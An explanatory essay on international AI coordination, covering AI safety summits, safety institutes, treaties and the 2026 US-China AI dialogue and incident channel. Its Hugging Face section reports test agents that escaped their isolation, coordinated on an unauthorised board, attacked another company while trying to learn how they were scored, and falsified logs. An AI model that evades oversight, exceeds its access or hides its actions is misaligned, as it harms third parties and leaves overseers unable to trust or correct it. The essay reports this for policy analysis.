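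She disputes several of these reasons. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, though some prominent researchers have returned to China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. China has a huge population under surveillance, but only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and developers in both countries pretrain their models on much the same material.

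Qian's examples mostly show that China couldn't use these advantages to overtake the United States during a short slowdown, though the advantages could still matter over ten years. But officials who treat every Chinese strength as a reason not to slow down will always find a reason, much as happened during the imaginary missile gap.

One way to test whether people really want a lead for the sake of safety would be to agree in advance on how large a lead is enough. Congress could, for example, require a slower pace for as long as an independent body estimated the lead at more than six months. Companies would then argue about how to measure the lead, and a hidden model in either country could make the measurement wrong. But with the threshold fixed, companies at least couldn't simply ask for a bigger lead each year.

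A country that overestimated its lead and slowed down might never regain it. Amodei fears that if Chinese projects got ahead, they would either take the risks that American companies had tried to avoid or gain enough military power to dominate democracies, for example with AI-controlled drones. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that every month of lead matters for safety too. On this view, a country could reasonably want a larger lead than its best estimate of what it needs.

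Bauschard replies that nobody has explained how a small advantage in frontier models would become military domination, since an army also needs factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make these unimportant, it isn't obvious that any government would still control it. Losing control could be as permanent as losing the race, so the fear of an irreversible mistake is also a reason to slow down.

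The uncertainty matters less for a short delay than for a long one. If the true lead were only three months, American developers could all stop for six weeks and still be ahead, even if China didn't slow down. A six-month stop could lose them the lead. Amodei's extra year or two is harder still to get without China's help. If copying halves the gap, as in the earlier example, a one-year stop would cut the American lead from 6.5 months to about two weeks, and China would catch up well before the end of a two-year stop.

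## What have attempts at international coordination on AI achieved?

Governments have been trying to cooperate on AI since 2023, through summits, scientific panels, a treaty and direct talks between the US and China. To judge what each attempt achieved, it helps to ask who joined, what they promised, whether the promise is binding, and who checks that they keep it.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

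In November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories also agreed to support a shared scientific assessment, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On the second day, a smaller group without China agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

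The most specific promises came from companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen developers, later 20, promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, publish plans for staying below it, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. They included OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published such plans, none of them Chinese. When Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause in February 2026, the Seoul commitments provided no way to enforce it. Governments at Seoul promised to work out common thresholds for severe risks, but China didn't sign their statement.

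France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to jobs, investment and the environment. About 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement. The United States and Britain, which had done the most to set up the Bletchley process, refused for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and didn't deal with the harder questions of national security.

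The United States and Britain returned as signatories with the New Delhi declaration, from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including China. The declaration is voluntary and mostly concerns wider access to AI and its economic benefits. Summit declarations have gained support since Seoul partly because they commit signatories to less.

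The most practical product of these summits is a network of national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models. Nine countries and the European Union founded the network in 2024, without China. Its members have run joint tests to see whether they get the same results from the same model, and the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. This gives governments rare access to frontier companies' unreleased models, but only when the companies agree to it.

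The network has since moved away from the word "safety". Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the network changed its name later that year. The American centre also tested DeepSeek's models and publicised real weaknesses in them, so a Chinese developer would have reason to hesitate before giving it access to its next model.

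### A treaty, a panel and a Chinese alternative

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The signatories include the United States, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Japan, but not China. They promise to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty binds only those that ratify it, and takes effect after five ratifications, including three from Council members. Those that ratify it then report to a joint conference on what they have done to carry it out.

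Even full compliance with the treaty would do little to slow an AI race, because it leaves out national defence, lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly doesn't cover research on systems not yet in use. These exemptions were among the concessions negotiators made so that governments with armies and intelligence services would sign.

The United Nations has nearly universal membership but no binding rules on AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first session planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises research but doesn't tell governments what to do, and neither body deals with military AI. When the assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American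 officials considered the panel UN overreach. The United States had also declined to back the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*.

China presents itself as the defender of the UN's role in governing AI. On 28 September 2026, its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the UN should be the main channel for this work, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). But China has also been setting up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with headquarters probably in Shanghai, and a foreign reporter at Guo's briefing described it as recently established.

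Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, but it is unclear whether these countries are members of the new organisation. If the organisation mainly spreads Chinese AI and trains foreign engineers, it could help poorer countries a great deal without making frontier models any safer.

### Armies at the table

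The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China refused. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

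The influence of rivalry was unusually clear at A Coruña, where most of the countries present declined even voluntary commitments that nobody would have inspected. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

### One meeting in Geneva

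American and Chinese diplomats have had more success when they have kept the subject narrow. In April 2024, the two countries' foreign ministers agreed to hold government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. China's foreign ministry led one side, and the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the other. The delegations never met again, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*.

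That November, Presidents Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their own accounts of the meeting, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The agreement has no means of verification, and an outsider couldn't easily check whether software or an officer would make the final decision. But neither government wanted a computer to start a nuclear war, so neither had much reason to cheat. The superpowers had accepted a biological weapons ban without inspections for a similar reason, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

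Biden left office two months later, and the official dialogue on AI stopped. It resumed only after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi that their governments should talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills began breaking into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The attack lasted three days. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

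OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. They also falsified logs to hide what they were doing, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster.

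OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering it, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to recognise that its agents were responsible. If the agents had attacked a Chinese hospital instead, Chinese investigators would have found a large, coordinated intrusion with falsified logs, and might have traced it to computers in the United States. If the investigators had asked the American government about it during that week, officials could have honestly denied knowing anything, and the Chinese government would have had to decide whether to believe them.

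Smaller incidents have already surprised foreign governments. VOA reports that Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health data. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect that the United States had done it on purpose.

The American and Chinese presidents had agreed in May that their governments would start talking, so the attack didn't cause the talks. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cites a Reuters report about the planned meeting from 21 July, a day after OpenAI's discovery. But the attack gave officials a real case to discuss. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the talks for the United States, later put "uncontrollable agents" first among the dangers he hoped both sides could agree on. He also held OpenAI's managers responsible for the attack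 and said AI companies could slow down whenever they wanted, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

### Two texts of one agreement

Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. They discussed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, and Bessent said the next day that they would continue the talks in Shenzhen in about two months. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of what the presidents had agreed.

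The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to take place by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), has the same two parts and puts the next round in November, but uses the term "AI". According to the White House, the two presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked about this, said it respected the American term but continued to write "AI".

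The difference in wording is mostly harmless, since both texts clearly concern the same technology. The omissions in both are a bigger problem. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House didn't define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody had explained what the two governments would tell each other through the channel.

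Trump also made clear that he meant to give up little. The day after the summit ended, he told reporters that the United States led by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Xi sounded keener on shared rules. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that he spoke at the White House of a joint responsibility to keep AI under human control. A country that is behind can more easily favour restraint, but China also accepted a narrow arrangement much closer to the American approach than to its own proposals for the UN.

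### What did they agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods is more valuable than a telephone line because it can prevent accidents as well as explain them.

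Six days later, his government released its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The meeting was friendly but produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade was an easier subject for the two countries than AI and chips.

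After returning home, Bessent described a larger achievement, telling the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. His wording varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally saying that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

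These are very different limits. If a human had to take part in every military decision, neither army could use a drone that chose its own targets. But if a human only had to approve the start of a major operation, a general could order an invasion and leave thousands of such drones to carry it out. Even the strictest version would let an officer approve an AI's targets every few seconds without really considering any of them.

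China described the conversation more vaguely. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts, and only Bessent's mentions military decisions. The same day, the two presidents and Russia's Vladimir Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The declaration does not mention AI, according to Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), which reproduces the full text.

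The 2024 agreement appeared in both governments' texts, while the evidence for this broader one is a television interview with Bessent, the US treasury secretary. Trump and Xi may well have said what he reported, since leaders often agree in private on things their officials haven't written down. But Chinese commanders would be unlikely to change their plans because of one side's account.

The next round of the official dialogue also seems not to have happened on schedule. According to The Free Press Journal, the South China Morning Post noted that Bessent and He did not appear to hold their follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. The officials might have met without announcing it, but both governments had publicly promised a round of talks by November and had little reason to hide one.

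### What would make the channel work?

A channel for reporting incidents could prevent a war over a misunderstanding, but only if somebody knows what has happened, decides it is worth reporting and calls the right office. Experts who spoke to VOA described most of these requirements.

The two governments need a common definition of an incident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report accidents, but it will not report its own attacks. It could report attacks by criminals or terrorists, which is presumably why Bessent's list of dangers also included such groups. At the Hong Kong forum in December, Gong Ke urged the two governments to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report, so they evidently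 hadn't done this yet. Three universities, from Hong Kong, mainland China and Singapore, organised the forum, according to *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026). Unofficial meetings like it would be a good place to draft a definition.

They also need a threshold, because important reports would be hard to spot if a government reported every misbehaving chatbot. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests reporting any case in which an AI agent gets into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The September talks concerned threats to national security. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold if it crossed the border, but it probably wouldn't count as serious harm or a threat to national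 security. If a government waited for serious harm before reporting an incident, the other side would already be looking for someone to blame.

Each government also has to hear about incidents from its own companies. The United States has no general federal law that requires AI developers to report them. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face attack would have to qualify under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within an hour, but it has no comprehensive AI law.

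A reporting law would only partly solve this problem, because companies can't report what they haven't noticed. Even if OpenAI had been required to report within an hour of learning what its agents had done, the American government would not have heard about the attack until nine days after it began.

Finally, the channel needs staff who understand the technology and can answer at any hour. Triolo thinks they could work in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson wants messages about any incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons to reach both leaders quickly. By early December, neither government appeared to have named an office to answer calls.

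The two governments have agreed to have a channel, but the definition, the threshold and the staff still seem to be missing, and domestic reporting requirements are incomplete at best. None of these would require inspectors or secret technology, and officials could probably write a first version in a few weeks if their leaders told them to.

Better procedures wouldn't solve a harder problem, which is that a government may have no immediate reason to report an accident its rival can't see. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital. If the United States keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that China will take it for an attack and retaliate, doing 50 units of harm. An honest call lowers that chance to 5%, which reduces the expected harm by 7.5 units. If admitting the accident does 2 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, the United States should call.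 Now suppose the agent deceives its developers but never leaves their computers. China can't see this, so there is no retaliation to prevent, and calling does 2 units of harm for no immediate benefit.

The channel would therefore be most useful for reporting accidents that the other country is likely to notice anyway. It would do much less to spread news of near misses, which would help other developers avoid the same mistake. Governments might report more near misses if the channel protected sensitive information well, and Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on that protection.

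The government receiving the call also has to believe the caller's explanation. If governments accepted "our agent escaped" as an excuse, a state could use it to cover a deliberate attack. The caller could share logs as evidence, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified their logs.

### Only talk, or a beginning?

Measured by the four questions, the whole record looks like this:

| Attempt | Who joined | Main promise | Binding? | Who checks? |
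|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Study the risks together | No | Nobody |
| Seoul summit, 2024: governments | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Work out common thresholds for severe risks | No | Nobody |
| Seoul summit, 2024: companies | 20 companies, including American and Chinese ones | Publish limits on risk and keep to them | No | The companies themselves |
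| Paris summit, 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | No | Nobody |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Widen access to AI | No | Nobody |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at its founding, without China | Test models and do research together | No | Members compare test results |
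| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The US, UK, EU, Canada, Japan and others signed, without China | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Once in force, on those that ratify | Members report to a joint conference |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members; the US voted against the panel's membership | Summarise the science and discuss it yearly | No | Nobody |
| Military AI summits, 2023–2026 | About 60 countries at first, 35 at the latest, without the US and China | Use military AI responsibly | No | Nobody |
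| China's AI cooperation organisation | Membership unclear | Cooperate on developing and governing AI | Unclear | Unclear |
| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | Both | Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons | No | Nobody |
| US–China dialogue and channel, 2026 | Both | Discuss risks and set up a channel for incidents | No | Nobody |

Nothing in this table obliges both the United States and China to test, delay or allow inspection of a model. A pessimist can reasonably conclude that rivalry has reduced coordination to talk. China has usually stayed out of the most demanding commitments, and when it has joined an agreement, the United States has often stayed out or the text has required little. Both countries left the military summits as AI weapons became more useful.

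Rivalry between the United States and China is only one obstacle to coordination. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration partly because it wanted more in it about security. American officials object to international governance of AI on principle, and have asked even the G20, a group of large economies that includes many American allies, not to govern it. Close allies have agreed to few binding limits on frontier models among themselves. A different American president might sign more agreements even if China's position didn't change.

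The optimistic reading is that bitter rivals usually start with something small. The 1963 hotline limited no weapons, but a test ban followed within weeks. In 1971, the superpowers agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, much as an AI incident channel would require. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, when the Soviet Union at first stayed silent as fallout reached other countries, governments on both sides of the Cold War took only five months to negotiate a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents. If an AI accident crossed a border as obviously, governments might very quickly define and staff an incident channel that barely exists now.

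These examples are reassuring partly because people remember the first steps that led to further progress. The Geneva talks of 2024 were also a first step. China and the United States have older crisis lines, but China has sometimes refused to use them when relations were bad, which is when an AI channel would be most valuable. China suspended several military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

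Experts on US-China relations have modest expectations for the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is a conversation about risks, including what each country could do about them at home.

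The pessimistic reading fits the summits better than the incident channel. Governments have had three years of summits to agree on common rules for frontier models, but the summits have moved on to other subjects. The channel was only about ten weeks old in early December, while the hotline took six months to go from an American proposal to a signed agreement. The missed meeting is a bad sign, but a delay of a few weeks doesn't mean the channel has failed.

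It should soon be clear whether the two governments are serious. They could name the offices at each end and publish a shared definition of an incident, even a narrow one. They could also send test messages, as the hotline's operators have done around the clock since the 1960s. The best evidence would be one government telling the other about an embarrassing accident during a dispute over chips or Taiwan. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also be occupied with tariffs and the host wants the group to leave AI alone. They could still agree there on a short bilateral text defining an incident, which would not require either country to slow its AI development.
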